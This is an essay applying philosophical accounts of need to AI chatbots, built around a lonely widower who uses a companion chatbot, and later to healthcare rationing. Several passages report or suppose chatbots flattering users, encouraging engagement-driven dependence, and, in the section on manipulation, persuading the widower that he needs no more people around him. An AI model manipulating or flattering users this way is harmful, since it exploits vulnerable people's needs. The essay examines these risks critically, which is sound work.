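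People can also learn from experience. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking versions' lead in engagement shrank by 62 per cent over 20 sessions, so a developer who asked for ratings after a month would have a more accurate picture than one who asked after a single conversation. But even then, people found those versions more engaging, without a matching benefit to their health, and were keener on AI companions in future. Telling people the source of a reply may not help much. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery influenced them just as much.

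The defender's best answer is that doing someone no measurable good is different from doing them harm. People watch television and do crosswords without expecting to become healthier. If the widower understands that the conversations won't improve his health and still enjoys them, he is in much the same position as Griffin's scholars. This seems right as long as he isn't giving up something he can't do without.

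A harder objection to answer is that AI can change what people prefer. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people form preferences partly through interaction with adaptive technologies. Suppose that after a year of nightly conversations with the chatbot, the widower cares less about seeing his friends. His new preference may be sincere and well informed, but the chatbot helped to produce it, so it is poor evidence that the chatbot has served him well. The defender could count only preferences that the widower would still endorse if he knew how he came to have them. But he might endorse this one, and then the defender would have to accept it or appeal to something other than the widower's preferences.

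A designer who took this view would show the widower during the day how he had been sleeping, then ask how long he wanted to talk that night. The chatbot would remind him of his answer when the time came. A few weeks later, the designer would ask whether he was glad he had spent those hours talking. If he still wanted three more hours, the chatbot would keep talking with him.

### Proposals to aim at well-being

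Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer at least one mode that they train and test for users' long-term well-being. Users who opt in could choose a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them, or a "coach" that challenges them. To limit paternalism, users could always overrule the AI. Ordinary preference training would remain the default for tasks such as coding.

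They define well-being as how much an interaction supports a person's long-term functioning and life outcomes, and suggest several ways to train for it. The cheapest is to score each answer for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone to live with uncertainty. A more expensive way is to train a second model to predict how a conversation will turn out. The most expensive is to follow people up and favour the conversations that left them with less regret. If someone keeps asking whether a silent love interest is just busy, a comforting answer may win every comparison, but after weeks of comfort the person may wish they had seen the truth sooner.

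The proposal is less of a break with preferences than it first appears, because regret is close to what a defender of informed preferences would measure. *Positive Alignment*, whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, is also closer to preferences than it first appears. It describes flourishing as covering health, life satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships, and it rejects satisfying preferences regardless of whether those preferences are appropriate. But it would have users and communities choose the goals, and it would let people have a system that simply follows instructions if they want one.

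AI companies use similar language in the documents that guide their models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to weigh "the needs of those it is helping". Under needs, it lists what people want from the conversation, the goals behind their request, the standards they would expect without mentioning them, their right to make their own decisions, and their well-being. Most of this list is about what people want or choose. One example is a user who asks for a word that means "happy" and might like several options, which is a need only in a loose, everyday sense. Under well-being, however, the document asks Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic.

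OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the Spec covers how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and behave safely. When OpenAI announced the February 2025 version, it said that models should help users "make their own best decisions". That version, since replaced, also let the assistant push back politely against a request that "runs counter to the user's best interests" (quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy*, 2026).

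None of these proposals or company documents appears to define a need. "Well-being", "flourishing" and "best interests" could each supply the standard a definition requires, but someone would still have to say what level is enough. A chatbot built on any of them could reasonably mention to the widower that he is sleeping badly, but its developer would still have to decide what it should do when he says he knows and asks it to keep talking.

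## What sets the standard for a need

One designer might say that the widower needs close relationships because everyone does. Another might say that he should speak to four people a week and speaks to only one. Both can be right, because they are partly answering different questions. A universal account explains what people must have and why going without it harms them, while a gap account describes how far a particular person is from having it.

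Each account also lacks something the other can supply. Subtracting the present level from the required one gives the gap, but the required level has to come from somewhere else, which is why Kaufman brought in self-sufficiency. A universal account gives a reason to require close relationships, but a designer cannot act on it without deciding how much company is enough and finding out how much the widower has. Human and Watkins in effect combine the two in their nutrition example, where functioning well is the standard and the need is the shortfall from it.

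A designer could therefore write every need in one form: to reach standard S, person A must have level L of X, and now has level M. For example, to stay healthy and take part in life, the widower must speak to four people a week, and he now speaks to one. People who accept this form can still disagree about whether the standard is a fact or a choice, how high it should be, and whether he still has the need once he speaks to four people a week.

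### Whether a met need is still a need

A need defined as the gap between L and M disappears when the gap closes, whereas a need defined as the requirement L remains. Colton and most other philosophers of need treat it as the requirement. Colton explains that the gap view seems natural because people rarely have reason to mention needs they have already met, and because they confuse one need with another. For example, a traveller who has bought a train ticket no longer needs to *get* one but still needs to *have* one.

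The disagreement matters much less if a designer records L and M separately. A school whose free lunches have ended hunger would then still list food as a requirement, with no shortfall, so nobody would cancel the lunches by mistake.

### Barry's objection and Wiggins's reply

It is harder to say whether the standard is a fact or a choice. Barry held that every claim about a need implies a further end, though he accepted that context sometimes leaves only a narrow range of ends, such as health. He still thought that needs were derivative and that "the only interesting questions arise in connection with the ends" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If he is right, the word "need" adds nothing of moral importance once a designer has written "to stay healthy", and objections to the specification should address the goal of health.

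Wiggins replied that "need" has two senses, and that in the categorical sense it already refers to avoiding harm. Many philosophers now reject the two-sense view this reply depends on and prefer Fletcher's view that "need" has one meaning and the context supplies the standard. Shaw (2023), in *The Necessity of 'Need'*, finds some support for Wiggins in the difference between the verb and the noun. An evil king can say that Tom "needs to be executed", but it would be odd for him to say that Tom "has a need" for it. Similarly, the noise in a room may need to stay below 80 decibels, but noise does not have needs. Shaw suggests that "has a need" refers to standards that belong to the subject, usually the subject's welfare.

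Welfare usually sets the standard for a need, but a strong desire can do so instead. A doctor might say that an addict in withdrawal has a need for heroin, without thinking that heroin would be good for him. A developer therefore cannot separate needs from cravings by searching users' messages for the noun "need".

*Two Philosophies of Needs* (McLeod, 2015) gives a better defence of Wiggins because it does not depend on what words mean. Barry may be right that people always need things *for* something, but it does not follow that every need exists because someone has a goal. A plant needs water to survive, whether or not anyone cares about the plant. Someone who has swallowed poison needs the antidote, whatever they now want. If "ends" means conscious purposes, Barry's view implies that a plant in a world without minds would need nothing, which is hard to believe. If "ends" also includes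 natural functions, Wiggins can agree that every need serves an end.

McLeod seems right that harm is not a goal people adopt, so a developer cannot remove a user's need for sleep by persuading him to stop valuing it. But Barry's objection still partly holds, because someone has to say what counts as harm, and that is harder to say for a bereaved man than for a plant.

But Barry goes too far in saying that only the ends raise interesting questions. The widower's family, his doctor and the chatbot's developer may all agree that he should not come to harm, yet disagree about whether going without visitors would harm him. They would need evidence to settle that.

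### What the idea of need leaves open

In *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction*, Fardell (2022) holds that meeting a categorical need is necessary for its own sake, that there is a fact about whether a person has the need, and that the person cannot simply decide not to have it. Fardell leaves open where the need comes from, how many people share it, and how minimal or expansive its standard is.

Most philosophers fill in the open features by describing needs that everyone shares, setting a fairly low standard, and saying that other people have some duty to help. Fardell argues that there are also "personal needs", which come from commitments central to a particular life, such as a vocation, a relationship or a cultural practice. If the widower's nightly prayers for his wife express a commitment of this kind, he may need to pray even though most people do not. He would not have chosen this need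 as he might choose a hobby, because he cannot drop the commitment at will.

The standard is therefore partly a choice and partly a matter of fact. A designer has to choose whether a system should protect a minimum or support whatever is central to each user's life. Once the designer has chosen, what the widower must have is a matter of fact, and both he and the designer could be wrong about it.

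### Wiggins's possible futures

Wiggins also tried to say exactly what it means to require something. As Colton summarises the definition, it starts with all the possible futures that share the actual past up to now. Wiggins leaves out those that are not realistic, given the state of the economy, technology and politics, and those that involve unacceptable acts. For example, people need money for shoes partly because stealing them is not an acceptable option. Then:

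A needs X at time t₁ if, for some time t₂, there is at least one remaining future in which A is unharmed at t₂, and A has X at t₁ in every such future.

For example, a type 1 diabetic needs insulin this week because every realistic future in which they are unharmed next month includes insulin this week.

Colton's example of a traveller stranded in the desert at nightfall is a problem for this definition. A campfire, warm clothes or a dune buggy could each save the traveller, but none of them is in every future where the traveller is unharmed. The definition therefore implies that the traveller does not need any of them, only something that provides warmth or a way out, which is a stricter sense of "need" than in ordinary speech.

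The dentist case is more damaging to the definition. Suppose someone has a painful but useful dental appointment tomorrow. At some moment tomorrow, they will be unharmed only if they skip it. The definition requires only one such moment, so it implies that they need to skip the appointment. A system using this definition would have to count avoiding any brief discomfort as a need, whatever the later benefits.

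Colton also imagines a bomb with a 70 per cent chance of going off, depending on the decay of certain atoms. Someone who walks up to it might survive, so staying away is not part of all the futures in which they are unharmed. The definition therefore implies that nobody needs to stay away, which is plainly wrong.

In all these cases, Wiggins's definition covers whatever always accompanies being unharmed, when it should cover only what makes a difference to whether we are harmed. A stranger example has the same problem. Every animal born a thousand years from now will be identical to itself. This is true in every possible future, including all the unharmed ones, so the definition implies that we need it to be true.

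### Colton's definitions

Colton therefore compares a person's life with the thing and without it. P is a statement about the present or future, such as "the traveller has a campfire tonight". A life is "satisfactory" when it is at or above a threshold, whose level Colton leaves open in the definition:

A now needs P to be so if and only if both of these are true:

(i) Without P, some period of A's future would fall below the threshold and go worse, on average, than it would with P.

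(ii) Without P, A's whole future would have a lower total value than it would with P.

The table applies this to several cases. The scores are invented, and 6 out of 10 is satisfactory.

| P | Score for the period, with P | Score without P | Whole future with P | Does the person need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a painkiller for an hour's headache | 7 | 3 | Better | Yes |
| Taking a weak painkiller when there is no other | 4 | 3 | Better | Yes |
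| Skipping the dentist | 7 | 4 | Worse | No |
| Drinking to forget a bad day | 5 | 3 | Worse | No |
| Having a luxury on a good day | 9 | 8 | Better | No |

Condition (ii) excludes skipping the dentist, and condition (i) excludes the luxury. The weak painkiller counts as a need even though it leaves the person below 6, because it makes a bad hour less bad. The traveller can now truthfully say that they need a campfire and that they need warm clothes, because either would leave them much better off.

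On this definition, whether someone needs a thing depends on what else is available. A person mending a chair needs a hammer and a nail, but if there is no hammer, they do not need a nail, because it is useless on its own. Passengers on a crashing plane with no parachutes need to put on a parachute and jump, but they do not need to jump without one. Similarly, the widower does not need a reminder about a bereavement group he cannot reach.

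To deal with the bomb, Colton replaces the value of a life with its expected value, which is the sum of the possible values, each multiplied by its probability:

A now needs P to be so if and only if it is now highly probable that, at the time of P,

(i) the expected average value of A's life for some period would be less unsatisfactory if P were so than if not, and

(ii) the expected total value of A's life from now on would be higher.

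Suppose a day near the bomb is worth 7 if it does not go off, which has a probability of 0.3, and 0 if it does. The expected value is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, compared with 7 for a day spent elsewhere, so people need to stay away even though the bomb might not go off. The words "highly probable" mean that needs can change as probabilities change. Someone does not need to attend a friend's wedding next week while the marriage is unlikely, needs to attend once it is going ahead, and no longer needs to if the couple cancel it.

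Small risks fit this definition less well. If driving without a seat belt adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying at the start of a day otherwise worth 7, the day's expected value falls only to 6.9993, which is still satisfactory. The definition may count the seat belt as a need anyway, because Colton gives a value of 0 to moments after a person's death. In some distant year the driver will probably be dead, so the expected value of that year is already below 6, and wearing the seat belt raises it slightly. But that is an odd reason to need a seat belt. By the same reasoning, people would need almost anything that made them slightly more likely to reach old age.

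Not knowing the facts causes a different problem. In another of Colton's examples, someone drinks from one of two cups and then learns that one contained poison. If they drank from the safe cup, an antidote would not improve their life. Colton says in that case they need it only in relation to their goal of improving their odds. A chatbot that cannot tell whether a user is in danger is in a similar position, and its designer should record a warning to the user as a precaution rather than as proof of a need.

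### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

Nobody can observe both sides of the comparison that Colton's definitions require, because the widower will either have visitors this year or not. But researchers can estimate the comparison for groups of people. Human and Watkins recommend that AI developers use Judea Pearl's formulas for necessity and sufficiency, which Tian and Pearl (2013) set out in detail in *Probabilities of Causation*.

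The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that someone who had a support and did well would not have done well without it. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that someone who lacked the support and did badly would have done well with it.

Suppose a charity arranges weekly visits for some bereaved people and not for others. A year later, 90 per cent of those with visits are doing well, compared with 30 per cent of those without. Calculating PN and PS from these figures requires two assumptions. Exogeneity means that the people in both groups would have done equally well, on average, in the same circumstances. The charity can expect this if it assigns the visits at random. Monotonicity means that the visits never cause anyone to do badly who would otherwise have done well. With both assumptions,

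PN = (0.9 − 0.3) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.67

PS = (0.9 − 0.3) ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.86

Suppose that, of 100 people, thirty do well with or without visits, ten do badly either way, and sixty do well only with visits. If everyone has visits, ninety do well, sixty of them because of the visits. If nobody has visits, seventy do badly, including the sixty whom visits would have helped. Those sixty need visits in both cases, which is another reason to say that a met need is still a need. But we can't tell from these figures whether the widower is one of the sixty.

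Monotonicity is doubtful here because some grieving people may find a weekly visitor a burden. Without that assumption, PN could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.78, and PS from 0.86 to 1. Both could be higher because, if the visits harmed some people, they must have helped more than sixty to produce the same totals.

Exogeneity matters even more. Tian and Pearl describe an invented lawsuit over a drug. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 people assigned to take the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 assigned not to. The formula for PN then gives (16 − 14) ÷ 16 = 0.125, so the drug looks unlikely to have caused any particular user's death.

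But the man in the lawsuit chose to take the drug. When people choose for themselves, half take it, and 2 in 1,000 users die, compared with 28 in 1,000 non-users. Deaths among non-users therefore amount to 14 per 1,000 people overall. According to the experiment, the same number would die if nobody took the drug, so none of the users would have died without it. The true PN is therefore 1.

People who choose a companion chatbot probably also differ from those who do not. For example, they may be lonelier to begin with, so a developer who simply compares users with non-users could be just as badly misled.

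### Moving the threshold

The charity's figures also depend on what it means by "doing well". Suppose it gave everyone a score from 0 to 100 for how they were managing, and counted 60 or more as doing well. Chaoge, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes*, extend the probability of necessity to outcomes measured on a scale like this. For a single threshold c, and with the same two assumptions, their formula is

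PN = 1 − (share who reach c without the support ÷ share who reach c with it)

Monotonicity now means that the visits never lower anyone's score. The table adds invented results for two other thresholds.

| Threshold | Reach it with visits | Reach it without | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (getting by) | 98% | 90% | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 60 (doing well) | 90% | 30% | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 80 (flourishing) | 40% | 4% | 0.90 | 0.38 |

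The people and their scores are the same in every row. If the standard is getting by, only 8 per cent of those who reach it with visits depend on them. That share rises to two-thirds if the standard is doing well and nine-tenths if it is flourishing. At the highest threshold, visits are usually necessary but often not enough, because most people score below 80 even with them. A support that helped only the worst-off people could show the opposite pattern, with PN falling as the threshold rose.

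Counting who crosses a threshold also misses some improvements. If someone's score rises from 20 to 35, the table shows no effect from the visits because the score is still below 40. Colton would count the visits as a need, provided that they also made the person's life better overall.

Chaoge and colleagues warn that dividing a continuous outcome into categories makes the results sensitive to where the divisions fall. Their method allows two thresholds at once, but someone must still choose them. They applied it to 4,642 births in Pennsylvania. For mothers who did not smoke and whose babies weighed at least 3,000 grams, they estimated a probability between 0.063 and 0.143 that the baby would have weighed under 2,500 grams if the mother had smoked. The range narrows to between 0.063 and 0.088 if smoking never increases birth weight.

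The World Health Organization defines low birth weight as below 2,500 grams, and babies under that weight face a much higher risk of death and lasting illness. The threshold is therefore justified independently of the study. A threshold of 60 rather than 55 on a scale of how well bereaved people are managing would be harder to justify. Soper observes that relativists object mainly to exact statements of what people need. The charity might find the same, since hardly anyone would object to "doing well" until it chose a number.

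### How high the standard should be

A low standard leaves out things that people clearly seem to need. Fletcher describes Felipe, who is flourishing until he falls ill. Without a transplant, he would survive and could still make his own choices, but he would enjoy life much less, be in moderate pain for long periods and find it harder to pursue his projects. Felipe seems right to say that he needs the transplant, even though he would stay above a bare minimum without it.

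Fletcher thinks it more plausible to measure harm against a person's current level of well-being. That gives the right answer for Felipe, but it is less helpful for people who have been badly off for years. A man who has been lonely all his adult life will be no worse off next year if nobody visits him, but he may still need company.

Colton's suggested threshold, a life that is going well in the ordinary sense, handles both cases. We often ask what a friend needs when we hear they are not quite doing well, but not when we hear they are doing well. People commonly think children need whatever will help them have good lives, and nobody mentions a lower standard. But it sounds doubtful to say that people need *very* good lives. This is reasonable evidence about how people use the word "need", although it rests on Colton's own sense of ordinary English.

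Under such a high standard, people have many needs that nobody has a duty to meet. Colton's examples include needing a wife, a miracle or good weather. David Miller designed his lower standard, a minimally decent life, for deciding what a society owes its members, and it suits that purpose better. How high to set the standard therefore depends on what the definition is for. A designer should choose the threshold before seeing the results, give a reason for it, and also report the results at other thresholds.

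If the charity only wanted people to get by, it could end the visits and see 8 in every 100 fall below its standard, but if it wanted them to do well, 60 in every 100 would fall below it. Either way, the charity could truthfully say it had based its decision on what bereaved people need.

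## Who can say what a person needs

The charity chose the threshold, and its staff would also have to judge who fell below it. The bereaved people, their doctors, their families or an AI system that had read their messages might judge differently.

Bradshaw's *Taxonomy of social need* (1972) lets planners keep such judgments apart by distinguishing four kinds of social need. The encyclopedia entry *Needs, Basic* defines them briefly. The table applies the four kinds to the widower, with some invented details.

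| Kind of need | What it rests on | The widower |
|---|---|---|
| Felt | What the person feels they want | He longs for company at night |
| Expressed | What the person says they need | He asks the chatbot for three more hours |
| Normative | A standard that someone set in advance | He sleeps five hours, and his doctor recommends seven |
| Comparative | The needs of other people | Other widowers nearby have a weekly visitor, and he has none |

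The four can easily give different answers. He may feel lonely but tell his daughter he is fine. A felt need in this sense is only a want, and an expressed need is a request. A normative judgment can be no better than the standard it is based on. A comparative judgment depends on the neighbours. If nobody in the town has a visitor, the comparison shows no need, however lonely they all are.

Chatbot users type in their expressed needs, and a system that offers people whatever similar users chose makes something like a comparative judgment.

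### Whether people can feel their needs

One reason to think the widower knows his own needs best is that he may be able to feel them. Most philosophers who have discussed the question agree that people can feel at least some of their needs, but McLeod argues in *Knowledge of Need* (2011) that nobody can feel any of them.

One of McLeod's examples is Al, who sees a pub on a long country walk and says that he needs a drink. He is probably right, but his thirst is only evidence of the need. Pain is different, because anyone who feels pain is in pain. If Al were taking a medicine that causes thirst, he could feel thirsty without needing a drink, and once he remembered the medicine, his thirst would no longer be good evidence. Someone with a stomach injury may need water but also need to avoid drinking it.

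Feelings can also suggest that something is wrong without showing what would help. Someone with recurring knee pain can't tell from the pain alone whether to take painkillers, do exercises or have surgery.

McLeod concludes that people learn about their own needs in the same ways they learn about other people's, by inference or from someone who knows. Gardeners see roses wither without water and infer that roses cannot flourish without it. Doctors draw on similar generalisations when they tell patients they need dialysis. A woman who reaches for her oxygen as soon as she is short of breath may not stop to reason, but she or her doctor must have worked out earlier that breathlessness meant she needed it.

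McLeod accepts that in everyday cases, people who say what they need usually know better than their listeners, and even experts such as doctors rely on what patients report to decide where to look. But a friend may sometimes know that someone needs something when that person is unaware of it, or even thinks they need to avoid it.

The argument is harder to apply to psychological needs. Self-determination theory treats relatedness as an experience, so if the widower says he lacks it, it would be odd to tell him he is mistaken. But he still has to infer what would supply it. Grief may work like Al's medicine, making him feel lonely even in a room full of friends because he misses his wife. His word is therefore very good evidence of how lonely he is now, but weaker evidence that three more hours with a chatbot would help.

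### The charge of paternalism

If other people can know what someone needs, they may be tempted to decide for that person. Critics quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy say that helping people according to need, while treating everyone alike, requires an outside body to decide what each person needs. They think this invites paternalism (overriding people's choices for their own good) and, at worst, authoritarianism. Outsiders may misjudge people's needs or weigh them differently than those people would, as in Griffin's example of the scholars and their library. People who receive help may also stop trying to meet their own needs.

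McLeod argues that we can't answer the critics by insisting that people feel their needs and so are the best judges of them, because this would only make the view convenient, which is no reason to think it true.

The more common answer, given by Braybrooke and by Doyal and Gough, is that people in need should help decide what they need and how best to provide it. This is a good answer for a charity, which can invite bereaved people to help plan its visits. It is less complete for a chatbot with millions of users, because the widower may disagree with what a panel of other widowers decided.

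Knowing what someone needs is different from having the authority to act on it. A doctor may know that a patient needs to drink less, but that doesn't entitle the doctor to pour away the patient's whisky. A designer can agree with McLeod that observers are sometimes right and still leave the decision to the user.

### Asking people with a questionnaire

METUX, short for Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience, is a model for assessing how a product affects autonomy, competence and relatedness. It considers these effects separately in several spheres, from the decision to start using the product, through its interface and the tasks it supports, to the user's wider life and society. A product can support these needs in one sphere and undermine them in another. The widower might find the chatbot easy to use, which supports his sense of competence at the interface, but lose touch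 with friends because of it.

Its questionnaires ask users to rate their own experience, with separate questions for support and frustration of each need. People are good at reporting their experience but may misjudge what caused it. For example, a widower who feels less lonely this month may credit the chatbot when the real reason is his daughter's visit.

Calvo and Peters (2025), in *Convivial Conversational Agents*, also point out that need scales rely on self-reports, so they can miss harm to a relationship or a group. In dementia care, which they study, a conversational agent might help a patient while the patient's carers gradually disengage. The widower's daughter might likewise ring less often because she assumes the chatbot is keeping him company. If he doesn't notice, his answers won't show it. Calvo and Peters recommend adding qualitative studies of families or communities, and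 involving those people in the design.

### An AI system fills in the questionnaire

Questionnaires take time, and it would be wrong to try out a bad chatbot on people in crisis. Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, avoided both problems by simulating everyone involved. GPT-4.1 played seven caregivers who had learned that day that a close relative had dementia, and who had no family or friends to support them. Their instructions gave each a psychological profile that included personality, resilience and ways of coping. Each then asked four language models for help, in conversations of up to ten turns a side.

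Another model, GPT-5.4, read the 28 conversations and filled in METUX's questionnaire about effects on the user's life. The table shows the average support score followed by the average frustration score, both on a scale from 1 to 7. Net support is support minus frustration, averaged across the three needs.

| Adviser | Autonomy | Competence | Relatedness | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.29; 1.05 | 5.14; 1.00 | 5.10; 1.00 | 4.16 |
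| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.90; 1.29 | 5.86; 1.10 | 5.05; 1.00 | 4.14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.90; 1.10 | 4.38; 1.14 | 4.52; 1.00 | 3.52 |
| Mistral Medium | 3.76; 2.10 | 3.67; 2.86 | 3.86; 1.14 | 1.73 |

The advisers differed significantly on every rating of need except frustration of relatedness, where nearly every score was the lowest possible. They did not differ reliably in how much the caregivers' stress or mood appeared to change. The ratings of need therefore showed differences in what the advisers did that the ratings of feeling did not, at least with so few conversations.

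Fonseca and colleagues call their statistics exploratory because the study had only seven caregivers, and each spoke to each adviser only once. The need scores also came from a single rater, an OpenAI model. One of the advisers was from OpenAI too, though the rater did not rank it first. Developers have since released newer models, so the method matters more than the ranking.

In another part of the study, four models served as raters, inferring the caregivers' profiles from their conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a single rater's reliability was 0.87 for personality traits but only 0.53 for confidence in one's ability to cope. Averaging the four raters' scores raised the second figure to 0.82. Feeling competent is probably more like confidence in coping than like a personality trait, so one rater's score for it may be unreliable too.

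### When neither the person nor the rater is human

Adding raters would still leave a problem, because the METUX questionnaire is meant for people to describe their own experience. Here one model judged how another model's replies would affect the life of a character played by a third. The character had no real relative with dementia or friends to lose touch with, and the advice could not later turn out well or badly. In Bradshaw's terms, this turned a measure of felt need into a normative judgment, based on a standard that GPT-5.4 acquired in training and that readers cannot inspect.

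Simulated people also lack some ordinary human limits. A language model playing a caregiver can process a long reply that a real caregiver might stop reading halfway through. The advisers wrote between 1.8 and 3.3 words for every word from the caregivers, and their average turns ran from about 280 to 590 words. Fonseca and colleagues regard this length as a serious failing because people in acute distress can take in very little.

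The researchers checked that the characters were consistent. The profiles that the four raters inferred had a correlation of 0.78 with the ones in GPT-4.1's instructions, compared with 0.41 when the instructions left the profile out. This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 can play a part, but not that real caregivers with those traits would talk or react in the same way.

McLeod's account suggests that the method also requires observing real people, because we can infer a need from its signs only if someone has seen what happens when people go without. Fonseca and colleagues propose that clinical psychologists rate some of the conversations, which would at least show whether human experts agree with the model. A better test would compare the model's scores with what real caregivers say at the time and how they are doing some months later. Until someone does that, the method is useful for finding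 advisers that are not ready to try on people, but a high score does not establish that an adviser meets anyone's needs.

### Asking people to help with the design

Wolfe and colleagues involved people from the start. They interviewed 14 certified trainers in Nonviolent Communication, a method that teaches people to recognise the needs behind what they and others say. They also asked 13 ordinary users of online communication to keep diaries and help design new tools. The resulting framework, Needs-Conscious Design, has three "pillars", which *SpeakSoftly* (2026), a later project on communication between couples, explains:

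- Intentionality: slow the exchange down so that people can reflect on it.
- Presence: do not let AI obscure the effort that a person has made.
- Receptiveness to needs: help people look for unmet needs instead of arguing about who is right.

None of these requires the software to decide what a person needs. A messaging tool could ask an angry sender what they are hoping for and leave the answer to them. Wolfe and colleagues also provide questions about consent, because even well-meant designs can change people's behaviour and process data about their emotions.

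The framework predictably adopts the way of talking about needs that the trainers were already committed to. The study had only 27 participants, so it offers design ideas rather than evidence that the designs work. But it did identify Empathy Fog, which a researcher with a ready-made questionnaire might never have asked about.

A larger study shows how far a ready-made questionnaire can differ from people's own accounts. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, yet even this group's overall scores on existing AI dependence scales fell on the "disagree" side.

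Many of those scales borrow from research on addiction and emotional attachment, but the young people mostly described turning to chatbots constantly to save time, and handing over learning, decisions and some of the work of managing their feelings. One programmer had noticed their coding skills fading after they switched from writing code to reviewing it. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship.

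Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales miss part of what dependence is like. That seems likely, but some participants may also have used "dependent" loosely, the way people say they can't live without coffee. Neither a low score nor a participant's own description is enough to establish whether that person is dependent. The researchers sensibly asked about other people too, and participants who knew someone dependent on chatbots described much the same pattern.

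People who described themselves as dependent used chatbots several times a day, and the others several times a week, but session length did not differ significantly between the groups. Some American states require companion chatbots to display a warning after three hours of use. That warning would never reach someone who consulted a chatbot forty times a day for two minutes at a time, and the widower would see it just as he was going to bed.

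Researchers who listen to users still have to interpret what they hear. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions and sorted what people sought from AI under the three psychological needs, placing companionship under relatedness, coping under competence, and moral and spiritual questions under autonomy. Someone who asks a chatbot about God might not see this as a need for autonomy. They also found that people valued being able to talk without burdening anyone. An observer who saw only the widower's long conversations could easily miss that reason and conclude that he had nobody to ring.

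### Needs as a means of manipulation

A system with all this information about its users could also be used to exploit them. Human and Watkins warn that needs-aware AI might one day hold more information about what people need, and how they meet those needs, than any earlier technology. People are often vulnerable when they try to meet a need. Whoever controls the system could demand something in return for meeting that need, or persuade people that they really need something else. Human and Watkins see a precedent in social media, where people routinely give up privacy for content that meets their social wants.

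A conditional offer works because the need is real. If the chatbot has become the widower's main source of company, its developer can double the price and he will probably pay. Persuasion works because, if McLeod is right that people learn their needs partly from others, they have no inner sense that would reliably expose a false claim about those needs. A chatbot might tell the widower that he doesn't need more people around him, only someone who understands him, and that could sound true to him when he is lonely.

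Telling people that they have misjudged their needs isn't always manipulative. A doctor might tell the widower that he needs sleep more than conversation, but the doctor can give reasons that the widower can check with someone else, and earns nothing if he goes to bed. The company behind the chatbot may earn more the longer he talks, so it should not be the only judge of whether he needs to talk. He should also be able to see what the system has inferred about him, correct it, and refuse to let the company use it for pricing or advertising.

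### When the widower and the designer disagree

A widower says he needs three more hours with a chatbot, but its designer looks at his sleep and thinks he needs fewer. Neither can settle the disagreement by consulting their feelings.

They could try to find out together. If he agrees, he might stop at eleven o'clock for two weeks and have a volunteer visit twice. Each morning he would note how he slept and how lonely he felt, and his daughter could add what she noticed. If he sleeps better and looks forward to the visits, he has learned something about his needs that he could not have felt beforehand. But if he lies awake until two and finds the visitor tiresome, the designer may have misjudged what he needs. Two weeks is a short time in a bereavement, so they might have to try again in the spring.

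If the user and his doctor still disagree afterwards, the designer should record both views and who holds each: he says he needs the conversations, and his doctor thinks he needs more sleep. If the record said only "needs less chatbot use", the next person to work on the system would not know that he had objected.

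## How the definition changes decisions in health care and criminal justice

Hospitals and prisons have too few nurses, treatments and course places for everyone who might claim one. If they ration these by need, their definition of need determines who gets help. A chatbot's designer can record that a user and his doctor disagree about what he needs, but a hospital or prison also has to decide whom to help.

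### Severity and capacity to benefit

When doctors say that one patient has a greater need than another, they may mean that the patient is more severely ill, or that treatment would do the patient more good, which health economists call "capacity to benefit". Sicker patients often have more to gain from treatment, but not when they have a disease that nobody can treat well.

*Severity as a moral qualifier of malady* links need and severity using a version of the formula "A needs X for Y". A person needs a treatment if there is a gap between their present health and some goal, and the treatment would move them towards that goal. The size of the gap is one way to measure severity. By this definition, a patient with advanced cancer doesn't need chemotherapy that would do nothing, although they may well need pain relief.

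This definition identifies who has a need but not whose need is greatest. Herlitz (2016), in *Indeterminacy and the principle of need*, finds five interpretations of need in use: an immediate threat to life, a shortfall in health now or over a lifetime, and a capacity to benefit now or over a lifetime. He thinks a reasonable principle has to combine shortfall with capacity to benefit. If only capacity counted, a severely ill patient and a fairly healthy one would have equal needs if they stood to gain the same amount, which seems wrong.

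Herlitz measures both factors in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in perfect health or an equivalent, longer period in worse health. A person's shortfall is the number of years until they turn 120, minus the QALYs they can expect. Their capacity to benefit is the number of QALYs that treatment would add.

In Herlitz's example, Anna has a spinal injury that will leave her paralysed from the waist down unless doctors treat it. With treatment, she will recover fully. Ben has severe schizophrenia, which treatment would ease only slightly. Herlitz gives Anna a shortfall of 20 and a capacity to benefit of 20, and Ben a shortfall of 50 and a capacity to benefit of 5. Which patient ranks higher depends on how much weight each factor gets.

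| Rule | Anna | Ben | Greater need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall only | 20 | 50 | Ben |
| Shortfall + capacity | 40 | 55 | Ben |
| Shortfall + 2 × capacity | 60 | 60 | Equal |
| Capacity only | 20 | 5 | Anna |

Herlitz then supposes that the best rule makes Anna's and Ben's needs equal, and introduces Charles, who has Anna's injury and a bruised shoulder. Charles's need is very slightly greater than Anna's, so it must also be greater than Ben's, and whether Ben got treatment would depend on a bruise. Herlitz finds this hard to believe. He concludes that some needs are neither greater than, smaller than, nor equal to each other, because nothing determines how much being worse off counts relative to having more to gain.

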